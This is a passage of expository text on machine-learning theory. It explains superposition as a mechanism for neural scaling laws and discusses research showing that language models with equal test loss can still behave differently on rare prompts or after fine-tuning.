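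*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes a possible mechanism. Its toy network compresses inputs made of many features into m dimensions, where m is much smaller than the number of features, and then reconstructs them. Training draws new data at every step, so there is no finite dataset to interpolate. The network can either represent the most common features perfectly and ignore the rest, or use overlapping vectors to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. These options resemble those of the narrow student networks described earlier, which could either copy some target neurons or average several.

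If the network ignores rare features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls like 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the number of dimensions, so the rate of improvement depends on the data. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature vectors. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so the loss falls roughly like 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

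In four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes almost half of it. This agreement with the toy network supports the superposition account but doesn't establish it, because the toy network has no transformer layers and the real models also differ in depth and training data.

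*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) recommends the opposite regime for language models. In its experiments with polynomials, test error depended strongly on the number of parameters in the under-parameterised regime and very little in the over-parameterised one. Since developers train a large language model only once, it argues, over-parameterisation is the only practical way to avoid a bad choice of size. The table of recent models shows that developers have chosen otherwise. They can do so because the loss of language models changes smoothly with size, approximately as

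E + A/p^α + B/n^β

where E is the unpredictability of text and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Small training runs can therefore guide the choice of size for a large one.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even an exact bound on the expected loss would not determine how a model behaves. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models with the same test loss can still respond differently to some prompts. They urge theorists to move from the interpolation regime, where many models minimise the training loss, to what they call the saturation regime, where many models also minimise the test loss. Language models have probably not reached such a minimum, since larger ones keep improving. But much of the argument also applies to models whose losses are only nearly equal, and it doesn't depend on how p compares with n.

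Their first example is a language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Every sentence obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data, and the test loss does not depend on how a model completes it. A model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's.

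Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on this language and gave them prompts of eight letters that broke the second rule. Averaged over 20 runs, 43.7% of the completions made the numbers match, whereas none did before training. The researchers then trained two more sets of models with an extra loss term, which rewarded such completions in one set and discouraged them in the other. All three sets reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers match, so testing them on more text of the same kind could not have distinguished between them. The 43.7% rate must therefore come from the architecture and the training procedure.

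Real prompts are seldom impossible, but they can be extremely rare. Suppose a model should give two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but swaps them. Its expected loss on that prompt rises by 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.8 nats. If such prompts make up one billionth of the text, the overall loss rises by less than two billionths of a nat, which no ordinary test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues use this idea to prove that a model can come as close as desired to a distribution that supports learning from examples in the prompt, and still give the wrong answer on long, rare prompts.

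Two models can agree on every prompt and differ only after further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hong Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Ordinary training of the larger transformer reached the same pretraining loss with different parameters, in a flatter region of the loss. After fine-tuning, the accuracies of the two versions of the larger transformer differed by 10%.
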